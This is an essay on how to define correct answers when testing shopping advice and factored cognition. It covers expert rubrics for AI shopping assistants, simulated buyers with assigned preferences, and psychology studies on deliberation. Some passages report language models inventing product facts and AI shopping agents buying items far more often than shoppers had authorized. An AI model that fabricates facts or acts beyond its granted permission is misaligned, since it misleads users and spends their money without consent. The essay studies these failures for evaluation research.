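
A new group of participants then chose which task to do. Of those who saw only the possible payments, 4.3% chose the worse task, compared with 92.3% of those who saw only the star ratings and 15.1% of those who saw both. The stars therefore misled some people who had all the facts.

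This result also counts against using later satisfaction as the standard. Random assignment was supposed to make satisfaction scores comparable. Meister and Reinholtz did assign the first group of workers at random, but an answer key based on those workers' ratings would still have marked a dominated option as the right choice. They think it unlikely that the worse task really made people happier, because these workers care a lot about pay. The effect is probably smaller for ordinary products, since the bonuses were designed to produce disappointment.

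### How much of quality buyers have in common

An expert ranking can be right for everybody only if buyers want roughly the same things. One way to make this precise is to split the value of a product to a buyer into two parts: a shared part, which is the same for all buyers, and a personal part, which varies independently from buyer to buyer. Suppose an expert knows the shared part exactly and knows nothing about the personal part. If both parts follow normal distributions, the formula above gives the chance that the expert's favourite of two products is also the buyer's, with r equal to the square root of the shared proportion:

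| Share of the variation in value that is common to all buyers | Chance that a perfect expert picks the buyer's better product |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 0% | 50% |

Durable goods such as washing machines probably belong near the top of the table. Almost everyone wants clean clothes and few breakdowns, although households differ in how much they mind noise. Wine and perfume probably belong much lower, because even a flawless critic who knows nothing about the drinker might do only a little better than chance at picking which of two bottles that person would enjoy more.

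An experimenter can estimate the shared proportion before relying on an expert. For wine, the natural method is a blind tasting, where everyone rates the same wines without seeing the labels or prices. If the tasters' rankings have little in common, there isn't much for an expert to be right about. Each taster should also rate each wine twice, because otherwise someone who scores inconsistently would look like someone with unusual taste.

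Buyers seem to make a similar distinction. Dai, Chan and Mogilner (2018) found that people rely less on reviews when they buy experiences than when they buy objects, because they believe reviews of experiences reflect objective quality less. A shopper who trusts reviews of luggage may therefore give reviews less weight when choosing between Alaska and Bali.

But people disagree about whether a difference between products is one of quality or taste. Across seven studies and several product categories, *Discrepant Beliefs About Quality and Taste* reports that consumers can have very different beliefs about how the same two products differ. One shopper may think that an expensive coffee machine is better, and another that it merely suits people who like strong coffee. An experimenter can't settle this by using their own judgment to sort product categories into quality and taste, and most products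 involve both. For example, everybody wants a laptop that doesn't crash, but preferences about how the keyboard feels are largely personal.

### Shopping advice marked by expert rubrics

Experts can write down what a good recommendation must contain instead of ranking products. Researchers who test AI shopping assistants have begun to do this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge marks one at a time. A rubric is rather like factored evaluation with the subquestions written in advance.

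*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) is a test from the company Mercor with 400 hidden cases, 100 of them about shopping. Across the whole set, 47 experts contributed, and those for shopping included personal shoppers, stylists and editors of shopping magazines. They wrote the requests and the criteria, about five criteria per shopping case, and reviewers checked each case several times.

In one published example, a man in Halifax, Canada, wants to buy his brother a laptop that runs the game Total War: WARHAMMER 2 without lag and costs no more than 800 Canadian dollars after tax. The rubric has nine criteria, which require two laptops with purchase links and set minimum requirements for the graphics card, processor, memory, storage and operating system. The price limit is a "hurdle", so a response that breaks it scores zero even if it meets every other criterion.

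A response that passes the hurdle gets a point for each criterion it meets. If a criterion concerns a fact from the web, such as a price, the judge also checks whether the sources the model retrieved support the claim, and subtracts a point if they don't. Suppose a response meets six of the nine criteria, invents the graphics score, gives a broken link and doesn't mention the processor. It scores (6 − 2) / 9, or 44%. If it had left out the graphics score instead of inventing it, it would have scored (6 − 1) / 9, or 56%.

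Mercor tested ten models in late November 2025, with eight attempts per case. OpenAI's o3 Pro did best on shopping with 45.4%, just ahead of GPT 5.1 and o3, which both got 44.7%. Newer models would probably do better. The breakdown is more informative, and the scores below can be negative because of the penalty for unsupported claims:

| What the criterion asks for | o3 Pro | GPT 5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
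| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The right number of products | 80 | 82 | 81 |
| A specific recommendation | 65 | 66 | 51 |
| A price, or a price within the budget | 11 | 23 | −28 |
| Required product features | 5 | 21 | −25 |
| A link | 1 | 15 | −54 |

The models rarely recommended the wrong number of products, but they often got facts about the products wrong. Expert tests and shop pages can provide the correct facts, so an expert answer key would catch many bad recommendations without anyone asking buyers about preferences such as how much battery life matters to them.

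An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked all the responses. It was also one of the ten models, and came last on shopping with 15.7%, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers. Its factual check compares a claim with the web page the model found, so a false claim can still pass if the shop's page is wrong.

The rubric also does little to rank the acceptable laptops. Two laptops that meet all nine criteria get full marks, even if one has twice the battery life. This resembles ruling out products that fail a requirement without then weighing the remaining ones against each other. In *CARTBench* (2026), a test of advice on complex and ambiguous requests, this is deliberate. Its experts write a rubric for each case from a shared set of principles, and the products they list are reference options, not the only right answers.

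The experts' expectations also affect the marks. The first requests written for *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* were very simple, and the models kept leaving out things the experts had expected, such as the price or a link. Mercor then added a short text to each request that stated these expectations. That made the test fairer to the models, but real shoppers' requests don't include such a text, so an expert would have to guess what they left unsaid.

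*LifeVal* (2026) tries to reduce this guessing by using context from the task writers' own ChatGPT histories. A rubric based on a real person's history can include details a product tester couldn't know, such as a medication that didn't work for that person last time.

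## The case for preferences fixed in advance by the experimenter

Expert tests can establish the facts about two laptops, but the right choice also depends on how much each feature matters to the buyer, which few buyers can specify. An experimenter can avoid this problem by fixing the preferences before the trial starts, either by writing them down or by paying someone to adopt them. On this view, the right answer is the product with the highest value under those preferences. The experimenter can compute it and score every trial without waiting or running surveys.

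Supporters accept that the buyer in such a trial is at least partly invented. A laboratory likewise checks a thermometer in ice water, which has a known temperature, before anyone uses it on a patient.

### Paying people to want something

Vernon Smith's *Experimental economics* (1976) set out a method called induced value. Economists wanted to test theories of markets in the laboratory, but those theories depend on how much people value goods, which nobody can observe directly. Smith's method lets the experimenter set those values. In a typical market experiment, the experimenter gives a participant a card with a promise to pay $5 for an otherwise worthless token. A participant who buys the token for $3 earns $2. The token is worth $5 to that person during the experiment, and the experimenter knows this because they wrote the card.

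The method assumes that people choose the higher-paying of two otherwise identical options. They may care about other things too, as long as nothing else in the experiment outweighs the money.

A participant who plays the traveller could earn $1 for each point in the total of the laptop they pick, or $7.90 for A, $5.80 for B and $4.60 for C. Their own taste in laptops shouldn't matter, because they don't take one home. The payment replaces their own preferences, whereas incentive-aligned conjoint analysis rewards people for revealing them.

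Close calls are a problem because few people will do careful arithmetic for a small gain. The buyer with a battery weight of 0.30, for example, would earn only 20 cents more for B than for A. The experimenter could instead pay $20 for each point above 6, so that B would earn $20, A $16, and C nothing.

### A trial with a simulated buyer

A simulated buyer is a program that holds the hidden weights and answers questions on the basis of them. A test of factored cognition could run like this:

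1. The experimenter draws a set of weights, computes every laptop's total and notes the best one.
2. The procedure under test receives the question "Which laptop should I buy?" without the weights.
3. Helpers answer subquestions about the laptops from specification sheets. The simulated buyer answers subquestions about the buyer, in words such as "battery life matters more to me than anything else".
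4. The procedure recommends a laptop, and the experimenter charges it the utility lost, which is the buyer's regret.

Regret also gives the experimenter a baseline. Suppose that half the buyers are travellers and half are editors, and that a lazy procedure recommends the same laptop to everyone:

| Laptop recommended to everyone | Loss for the traveller | Loss for the editor | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
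| A | 0 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| B | 2.1 | 0 | 1.05 |
| C | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.45 |

A procedure that loses 0.85 points on average does no better than recommending A without questioning the buyer, so questioning helps only if it brings the average loss below 0.85.

This design removes several difficulties of the other standards. The same simulated traveller can face every procedure, so the experimenter learns how much the traveller would have valued the laptop they didn't buy. The experimenter can also tell a malicious adviser to argue for B when the buyer is a traveller, and can even recreate the knowledge gap from Ought's reading experiments by showing the buyer's card to the advisers but not to the judge.

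### From shopping lists to graded scores

Early shopping tests used a list of requirements and no weights. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, copied 1.18 million products from Amazon into a simulated shop. They showed crowd workers one product at a time and asked them to write an instruction that would lead a shopping program to it, and so collected 12,087 instructions. In one example, the shopper wants black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. The answer key turns this into two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit. The score is:

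r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes required + options required + 1)

Waterproof, soft-soled red sneakers at $85 meet three of the four requirements and score 0.75. The factor r_type lowers the score when the program buys the wrong type of product. Without it, a program asked to buy butter could earn credit for plant-based meat, since both may be "cruelty-free" and come in packs of two. Any product that meets every requirement gets full marks, even if the worker was looking at a different one.

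In 2022, the best model earned full marks on 29% of the instructions and human experts on 59%. A rule that bought the first search result earned full marks on only 9.6%, but its average score was 45.6 out of 100, so partial credit made a very crude method look respectable. The score also gives every requirement equal weight, as Mercor's rubrics later did for everything except the price limit. Sneakers in the wrong colour lose as much as sneakers over the budget, and if the traveller and the editor listed the same features, the same purchase would score the same for both.

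Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023) used weighted preferences in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*. In one task, an assistant helps someone plan a visit to three places in a city. For each game, a program randomly draws ten preferences, such as one for places with Wi-Fi, and gives each a hidden weight. The person sees the preferences only as strong or mild likes and dislikes, because real people can't put numbers on theirs. The person also sees the score of each itinerary the assistant proposes, because Lin and colleagues reason that people know how they feel about a plan even if they couldn't have named their preferences beforehand.

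The final score runs from 0 for the worst possible itinerary to 1 for the best. Lin and colleagues contrast this with a success rate, which doesn't show how close a decision came to the best one. Their formal objective also subtracts a penalty for every message. In a test of factored cognition, such a penalty would lower the score of a procedure that asked hundreds of subquestions to find a marginally better laptop.

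A score scaled from the worst option to the best depends on which other laptops the shop sells, though. B scores 0.36 for the traveller. If the shop also sold a laptop with a total of 0, B's score would rise to 0.73, although the traveller would still lose 2.1 points by choosing B. If the shop sold only A and B, A would score 0 for the buyer with a battery weight of 0.30, although choosing it would lose that buyer only 0.2 points. Plain utility lost is easier to interpret when all the questions use the same scale.

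Newer tests often have a language model play the buyer. Each simulated decision-maker in *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) has a utility function that it doesn't reveal directly. It expresses its preferences in conversation, and the function scores the resulting decision. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) points out that the quality of such a benchmark is limited by how well its simulated users keep to their profiles. If the simulated traveller starts to insist on speed halfway through, a procedure that takes this into account will recommend B and lose 2.1 points.

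### Twenty shoppers who know what they want

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built a shopping test in which the agent has to discover the preferences of 20 simulated shoppers. The test covers ten product categories, each with three features. For laptops, these are the form factor, the type of charging adapter and the position of the webcam. Each shopper prefers some versions of a feature, accepts others and dislikes the rest.

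The shopper makes a vague request, such as "Help me buy a laptop that suits my preferences", and the agent picks one of three products or buys nothing. A product is acceptable only if the shopper prefers or accepts all three of its features. Each wrong product combines features the shopper loves with a single feature that rules it out.

Two programs play the shopper. Before the purchase, a language model answers the agent's questions, but only about the features the agent mentions. Afterwards, a simple set of rules decides whether the purchase was right and, if not, identifies the feature that was wrong, so the language model can't change the verdict.

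Liang and colleagues compared four agents. One had no memory of earlier purchases. The others did, and could ask one question before buying, hear afterwards what was wrong, or both. The agents practised on 45 purchases per shopper, which they went through several times, and then made 45 new purchases per shopper without any help. Liang and colleagues then reshuffled every shopper's preferences and repeated the whole process. The table shows the share of correct decisions in the two tests:

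| Agent | Original preferences | Reshuffled preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, may ask before buying | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory, hears afterwards what was wrong | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Memory, both | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Picking at random among the four options would score 25%, so the agent without memory did little better than guessing. Even the best agent got most of the first test wrong. The higher scores after the reshuffle probably come from the extra round of practice, which couldn't help an agent without memory.

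Because the preferences are fixed, Liang and colleagues could also prove a limit on the agent's chance of making a wrong purchase. If the agent chooses its questions well enough that each answer leaves at most 1/m of the remaining chance, then after k questions that chance is at most 1/mᵏ. With m = 3, two questions reduce it to at most one in nine. The proof assumes that shoppers always answer truthfully and without mistakes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is noisy and that their agent cannot handle a confused user.

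The test also covers only part of a purchase decision. It checks whether an agent can rule out products that fail a requirement, and it counts all mistakes equally. An agent could get every question right and still be bad at deciding whether a longer battery life is worth a slower processor.

### When the profile doesn't settle the answer

Even a detailed profile leaves some questions open. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked when an AI agent that shops for someone may buy without checking with them first. They built their cases from real histories of clothing purchases and hotel reviews. Each family of cases starts from an ideal purchase, in which the item suits the shopper's taste, the product information answers the shopper's usual worry, returns are possible, the price is normal and there is no hurry. Most of the other cases differ from it in only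 one of these ways.

To make the answer key, fifteen people, including two of the paper's authors, played the shoppers from written profiles. They chose the furthest step they would allow the agent to take: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". Together they gave four or five answers for each of the 270 cases.

Sixteen language models then acted as the agent. When the evidence described the item as a poor match for the shopper's taste, the models went ahead with the purchase 89% of the time, although only 29% of the human answers in those cases allowed an automatic purchase. When the price was 20% above the shopper's stated limit, the models went ahead 0.4% of the time. An experimenter who assigns buyers only a budget may therefore overestimate how well a model respects preferences.

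The fifteen people didn't agree much with each other either, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even for the ideal purchase, 37 of the 63 answers withheld permission to buy automatically. The instructions told them to apply their own standard to the agent, and their standards evidently differed. Assigned preferences determine the right answers only to the questions they cover, and here they covered taste and budget but not permission.

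Shimizu and colleagues found that a person's standard for allowing automatic purchases is partly predictable. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's answers in other cases with a median score of 0.79. A model trained on everybody else's answers did much worse. Because nobody judged the same case twice, the study can't show how stable these standards are.

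Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's standard into a short written policy and gave it to the models. Without the policy, the models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where that person hadn't authorized a purchase. With it, they bought in 11% to 48% of those cases, but the share of permitted purchases they failed to make rose from 15% to 36%. The policies came from the same cases the models then faced, so the test shows that the models can follow a written rule, but not that the rule would work in other cases.

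This suggests that an experimenter could make assigned preferences less artificial by inferring a profile from a real person's answers and giving it to a simulated buyer.

### Matching against a list

Critics can object that fixing the preferences removes the hard part of the task, which is working out what the buyer needs. Once the experimenter writes that Bob "needs cheering up, likes short chapters, has $15", the task is no longer open-ended, because anyone can check a book against the list.

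The instructions for simulated buyers sometimes make this explicit. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model plays a person talking to a robot assistant, with instructions to treat the written profile as its complete set of preferences and not to invent others. If the robot asks about something outside the profile, the simulated person should reply with something like "I don't really care". A real buyer asked about the webcam might realize only then that it matters, because their mother calls every Sunday.

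A worse problem is that the list can make the answer key wrong. Suppose the experimenter gives the video editor weights for battery, speed and lightness but forgets about software, so B is the best choice according to the key. A helper who recommends A because the editing software doesn't run on B loses 1.7 points, even though that was the most useful observation anyone made.

Experimenters can make the list of preferences less simplistic. Lin and colleagues note that the score could be any function of the decision, so battery life could count only for laptops under two kilograms. Liang's near misses contain hidden deal-breakers, and the simulated shoppers in Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin's sweater study form some preferences only after they get help. But the experimenter still plans every surprise, and after enough trials an adviser can learn what kinds to expect.

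### Choices that fit two explanations

Instead of a list of preferences, an experimenter could give the advisers a record of the buyer's past choices. This is more realistic, but the record may not show what the buyer cares about. If a traveller's last five laptops all had long battery lives and silver cases, the record fits both a buyer who wants long battery life and one who wants a silver case.

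Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested what language models infer from a user's past choices. They paired a deep value, such as avoiding harm, with a surface feature, such as formal language. A model saw up to 40 choices in which a simulated user always preferred the option with both. It then predicted whether the user would choose an option with only the value or one with only the surface feature. The scenarios came from eight areas, including commerce.

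Across nine models, the predictions followed the underlying value only 30% of the time, so the models mostly based their predictions on the surface feature. Showing the models 40 past choices instead of 5 made no difference, which makes sense because all the choices were ambiguous in the same way. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the figure to 33%.

The record supports both explanations equally, so these predictions aren't necessarily mistakes. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable guess, and they describe the perfect overlap as a worst case, since real records are usually messier. In a test with assigned preferences, the experimenter can resolve the ambiguity by letting the advisers ask questions. The answer to "Would you buy it in black?" separates the two explanations, and a procedure that never asks such a question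 deserves its low score. If the advisers can't ask, the experimenter should include some choices in the record that distinguish the explanations.

### Simulated buyers who don't shop like people

When a language model plays the buyer, it may also choose differently from a person. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave twelve models a total of 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of a product. The context varied, for example between buying a treat after earning a small reward and making an ordinary purchase.

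All twelve models chose the premium version more often in the indulgent contexts, on average more than twice as often. People shift in the same direction. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people do this because an indulgent context makes them care more about quality and less about price. For the ten models where they could measure this, only 26% of the model-context combinations showed both changes. The models made human-looking choices but seem to have reached them in some other way.

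The models also leaned towards the premium version when there was no special context. A simulated buyer without a firm budget might therefore accept an expensive recommendation that a real buyer would refuse. The evidence that the models differ from people is indirect, because Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and with earlier studies of people, and did not put the same questions to human participants.

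Liang and colleagues' design avoids much of this problem because the model only talks, and a set of rules determines whether the purchase was right. But what the model says may be too helpful. A real person who says that battery life is "about a third" of the decision may have no idea, while the same statement from a simulated buyer with a weight of 0.33 is accurate.

### Finding out and using what the buyer wants

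Supporters of assigned preferences can concede most of this and still defend the test. Any good procedure has to find out what the buyer wants and then choose accordingly, and a trial with hidden weights tests whether it can do both. A procedure that can't extract three weights from a cooperative program is unlikely to do better with a person who has never thought about their own.

The experimenter can also tell the two abilities apart by asking the procedure to report the weights it has inferred. The editor's real weights are 0.2 for battery, 0.7 for speed and 0.1 for lightness. If the procedure reports 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, A beats B by 7.1 to 6.6 on those weights, so it recommends A and loses 1.7 points. The fault is in the weights it inferred, since it used them correctly. If it had reported the right weights and still recommended A, the fault would be in how it combined the answers. For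 the traveller, an estimate of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 is also wrong, but A still wins by 7.5 to 6.2, so the procedure loses no points.

Another way is to run the same trials but give the weights at the start. Saracay and colleagues did something similar with their shopping assistant, and most of its failures came from not finding out what the buyer wanted.

A good score is harder to interpret than a bad one, because it may depend on how cooperative the simulated buyer was. To check this, the experimenter could use Smith's method and give the same cards to paid participants, who would misread some cards, lose patience by the twentieth question and describe a weight of 0.5 in different ways. If the procedures that do best with the simulated buyer also do best with these people, the experimenter can run most of the trials with the simulated buyer. If they don't, the simulated buyer was probably too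 cooperative.

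## Whether reasoning step by step improves a purchase or distorts it

A simulated traveller's weight on battery life stays at 0.5 through twenty subquestions. Real buyers' preferences may be less stable. Some psychologists have found that people's preferences can change when they explain them.

If that happens, two of the answer keys give different results. Suppose a procedure breaks a purchase into subquestions, and the buyer thinks about each one and chooses a product they sincerely prefer that afternoon. The procedure has worked if the right answer is the buyer's considered preference. But if the preference fades within a month and the buyer wishes they had taken the other product, the procedure has failed by the standard of later satisfaction. Supporters of considered preference expect more thinking to remove a buyer's errors, so it matters whether thinking can also add errors.

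### Explaining a taste for jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students rate five strawberry jams that ranged from good to bad in a ranking by Consumer Reports experts. After tasting the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major.

The students who wrote about their major ranked the jams much as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.55. For the students who explained their tastes, the correlation was 0.11. If we apply the formula from the comparison of star ratings and laboratory tests, the first group would agree with the experts on about 69% of pairs of jams and the second on about 54%, which is close to a coin toss. (This is only rough, because there were just five jams.)

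Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people can have a sensible overall reaction to a jam without knowing why. When asked for reasons, they mention whatever is easy to name, perhaps that the jam is chunky, and then rate it to match.

The psychologists Newell and Shanks raise some doubts about the jam study in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, perhaps because they thought the experimenters would check. Most of them tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they may have mixed the jams up. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed more with the experts'. Five people are too few to show much, but an experimenter who asks a buyer about a product should probably do so while the buyer still has it in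 front of them.

The second experiment is closer to factored cognition. Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students to choose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course, which is close to a weighted sum without the final addition. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, whereas judging many attributes makes people's opinions more moderate, so the options start to look alike.

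The laptops show how the second kind could change a purchase. For the video editor, who cares mostly about speed, laptop B beats laptop A by 1.7 points. If commenting on every attribute pulled the editor's weights halfway towards equality, B's lead would shrink to 0.35 points. If the editor weighted all three attributes equally, A would win by one point. The traveller would choose A either way. Such a shift could therefore do the most harm to buyers who care a great deal about one attribute.

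The "expert opinion" in the course experiment came from student evaluations, so it was closer to a measure of other buyers' satisfaction than to a laboratory test. A student who picked a poorly rated course may have had a good reason, such as wanting Fridays off.

### Posters to take home

Wilson was uneasy with the standard he and Schooler had used, which was expert preference. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, concede that if experts prefer one jam and we prefer another, nobody is worse off as long as we like what we chose. They therefore ran an experiment that judged choices by the choosers' own satisfaction.

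They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters from 1 to 9, and then the experimenter unexpectedly let them take one home. They chose alone, from bins of rolled-up posters, so that nobody would see what they picked.

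An average of 25 days later, another experimenter phoned the participants without knowing which of them had given reasons. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it, and planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for. Wilson and colleagues put the answers on a common scale where 0 is the average.

| | Gave reasons | Gave no reasons |
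| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the Monet or the Van Gogh | 64% | 95% |
| Rating of the chosen poster before taking it home | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Satisfaction about 25 days later | −0.26 | +0.26 |

On the day, the women who gave reasons liked their chosen posters at least as much as the others did, and the difference appeared only in the later phone calls. An experimenter who used considered preference as the standard would have seen nothing wrong, and might even have treated these women's choices as the answer key because they had thought harder.

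People usually like what they have chosen, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that without this tendency, the women who gave reasons might have been even less satisfied.

The proposed explanation is that the reasons faded. A woman who chose the cat poster because its caption was funny didn't think of that reason each time she saw it on her wall. She went back to looking at posters as she usually did, and women who looked at them that way mostly didn't like the cat.

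Women who gave reasons and still chose an art poster were less happy with it (−0.10) than women who chose one without giving reasons (+0.23). This doesn't fit the explanation well, because if the damage came from a changed choice, the two groups should have been equally happy. The groups are small, and the women sorted themselves into them by choosing, so the difference could be chance. But explaining a preference might spoil some of the pleasure even when it doesn't change the choice.

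The whole experiment is also small, since only 40 women answered the phone, 20 in each group. The reported test result corresponds to a gap of about 0.73 standard deviations, but with so few people the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4.

### The parts of a preference that are hard to say

The women's written reasons show where the change came from. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster). For the art posters, the numbers of reasons for liking and disliking were closer (1.59 against 1.20), although the women who wrote about something else strongly preferred the art. It seems to be easier to say what is good about a captioned picture of a cat than about a painting of water lilies. Within each woman's answers, the attitude implied by her reasons correlated with her later ratings at 0.93.

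An invented example shows the same thing as a sum. Suppose a buyer cares mostly about the mood of a poster, with a weight of 0.6, and gives 0.2 each to its message and its colours. The buyer can talk about the message and the colours but has no words for the mood:

| Poster | Mood | Message | Colours | Total | Total without mood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monet | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
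| Cat | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4.6 | 7.0 |

In the last column, the message and the colours each have a weight of 0.5. The buyer should take the Monet, but anyone who relies only on what the buyer said will recommend the cat.

Preferences that are hard to put into words are a bigger problem for factored cognition than they were for the students. The students could see the posters, and most of those who gave reasons still chose an art poster. A helper sees only a written subquestion and a written answer. The buyer may never see the helper's reasoning, so it need not distort the buyer's taste, but the recommendation still leaves out whatever the buyer couldn't say.

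The effect was stronger among women who had taken fewer art courses. Their satisfaction was +0.21 when they gave no reasons and −0.54 when they did, compared with +0.14 and −0.02 among women who had taken more. The formal test of whether the effect differed between the two halves of the sample was not significant, but a narrower test of the pattern that Wilson and colleagues had predicted was. They think that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs, so whichever reasons come to mind will point the same way. This is a problem for decomposition research, where the buyer usually knows less than the advisers.

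Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who focused on their feelings without trying to explain them didn't change their attitudes in this way. "How do you feel when you look at it?" may therefore be a safer subquestion for a buyer than "Why do you like it?"

Someone who favours considered preference can object that writing half a page about a poster is hardly careful thought. Wilson and colleagues agree that a longer and deeper analysis might not do the same harm, but add that people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. A better defence would be to ask the buyer to choose again a few weeks later, without asking for reasons, and to count the preference only if it stays the same. This would probably have ruled out the cat posters, but the answer key would no longer be ready within days,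 which was one of its main advantages over later satisfaction.

### Cars, sofas and anagrams

Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006), in *On Making the Right Choice*, made the much broader claim that people should think carefully about simple purchases and leave complex ones to "unconscious thought", their term for whatever the mind does with a problem while its attention is elsewhere. They argued that conscious thought can follow exact rules, such as a maximum price, but can handle only a little information at once and tends to give some attributes too much weight.

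In their first experiment, participants read about four made-up cars with either 4 or 12 attributes each. The best car had good values on 75% of its attributes, two had them on 50%, and the worst on 25%. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes. Others spent the four minutes solving anagrams, knowing that they would have to choose afterwards. With 12 attributes, 60% of those who solved anagrams chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who thought about the cars, which is no better than picking at random.

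Dijksterhuis and colleagues then looked at real purchases. They asked 49 students how much they had thought about a recent purchase beforehand and how satisfied they were with it. Students who had thought more were more satisfied with simple products (a correlation of 0.57) but less satisfied with complex ones (−0.56). The researchers also stopped 54 shoppers as they left one of two shops and phoned them a few weeks later. Shoppers who had thought more were more satisfied at Bijenkorf, a department store that sells clothes and kitchen accessories, but less satisfied at IKEA.

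These results are about satisfaction, so they bear directly on the disagreement between the standards, but they are weak evidence because nobody assigned the IKEA shoppers to think a lot or a little. A person who spends weeks thinking about a sofa may be hard to please or have a living room that is hard to furnish, and would then have been less satisfied however they had decided. Dijksterhuis and colleagues acknowledge that the two shops may attract different customers, but self-selection within each shop seems a more serious problem.

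The car experiment assigned people at random, but had only about 20 in each group. The 35-point gap between 60% and 25% has a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making* points out that the experiment needed a third group that chose immediately. Without that group, nobody can tell whether the anagrams helped or the four minutes of thought hurt.

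The experiment also used an odd answer key, which counted the car with the most good attributes as the best. Calvillo and Penaloza (2009), in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious*, report the criticism that this car isn't necessarily the best one. Newell and Shanks observe that this kind of scoring can make the number of cupholders as important as fuel economy. The scoring assumes a preference that participants were never given. The same rule would choose laptop A for the video editor.

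### Repeating the car experiment

Other researchers soon had trouble getting the same result. Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, repeated the study with 98 Australian students and found no clear advantage for unconscious thought. He then combined the results of 17 experiments and again found little evidence of one. Supporters of the theory replied that the effect appears only under certain conditions, such as when people try to form an impression of the cars and the distracting task is of the right kind.

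Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, ran a large experiment that met those conditions. Each of 399 students made two choices, one between four cars and one between four apartments. They saw the 48 facts about each set one at a time, for 2.5 seconds each. Before one choice they thought about the options, and before the other they did a word-search puzzle for three minutes. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be chance. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that the results were about 7.8 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the size that supporters had reported.

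They also collected 61 published results from experiments of this type. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured deliberation, and 45 showed no significant difference. The twelve came from the less precise studies, most of which had few participants. The average advantage of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, which fell to 0.02 after a correction for studies that had probably gone unpublished.

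This is good evidence that doing a puzzle doesn't help people choose a car, but it isn't evidence that thinking helps. The students who could take as long as they liked thought for only 23 seconds on average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that people decide while reading the facts, and that those who then deliberate only look for confirmation. If so, these experiments barely test deliberation. The students who deliberated also had to work from memory, whereas helpers in factored cognition have the documents in front of them.

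The large experiment also defined the right answer as the original did, by the number of good attributes. It therefore doesn't test the claim about shoppers' later satisfaction, or the jam and poster results, where people wrote down their reasons instead of just thinking.

No one seems to have independently repeated those results on this scale. The closest thing to a repeat of the poster study is *On the benefits of thinking unconsciously* (2006), by Dijksterhuis and van Olden. Dijksterhuis and colleagues cite it, together with the 1993 study, for the finding that people who chose one of five posters after thorough thought were less satisfied than people who had only looked at the posters briefly. But it comes from the same research programme as the car experiment, so a result from another laboratory would be more convincing.

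Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, also from that programme, reports five experiments in which deliberation made people's preferences less consistent. This would matter if considered preferences were used as the right answers, because even a perfect procedure scores lower when buyers often change their answers.

*Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (Replication Index, 2022) reports that publications on unconscious thought have slowly decreased since 2011, while citations have continued to rise. An experimenter who reads that complex purchases go better without conscious thought should check which evidence the writer cites.

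### Where splitting should help

The idea of writing reasons down separately is much older than these experiments. In 1772, Benjamin Franklin advised a friend who was considering a job offer to divide a sheet of paper into two columns, for and against, and fill them in over three or four days before weighing the reasons against each other. He thought this made him less likely to take "a rash step".

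The theory behind the car experiment gives Franklin some support. If the trouble with conscious thought is that it can't hold 48 facts at once, the natural remedy is to consider fewer at a time. Twelve helpers could each compare the four cars on one attribute, so each would look at only four facts. Helpers can also apply a price limit exactly, which Dijksterhuis and colleagues count as a strength of conscious thought. But splitting the comparison doesn't address their other complaint, that people who think consciously give some attributes too much weight.

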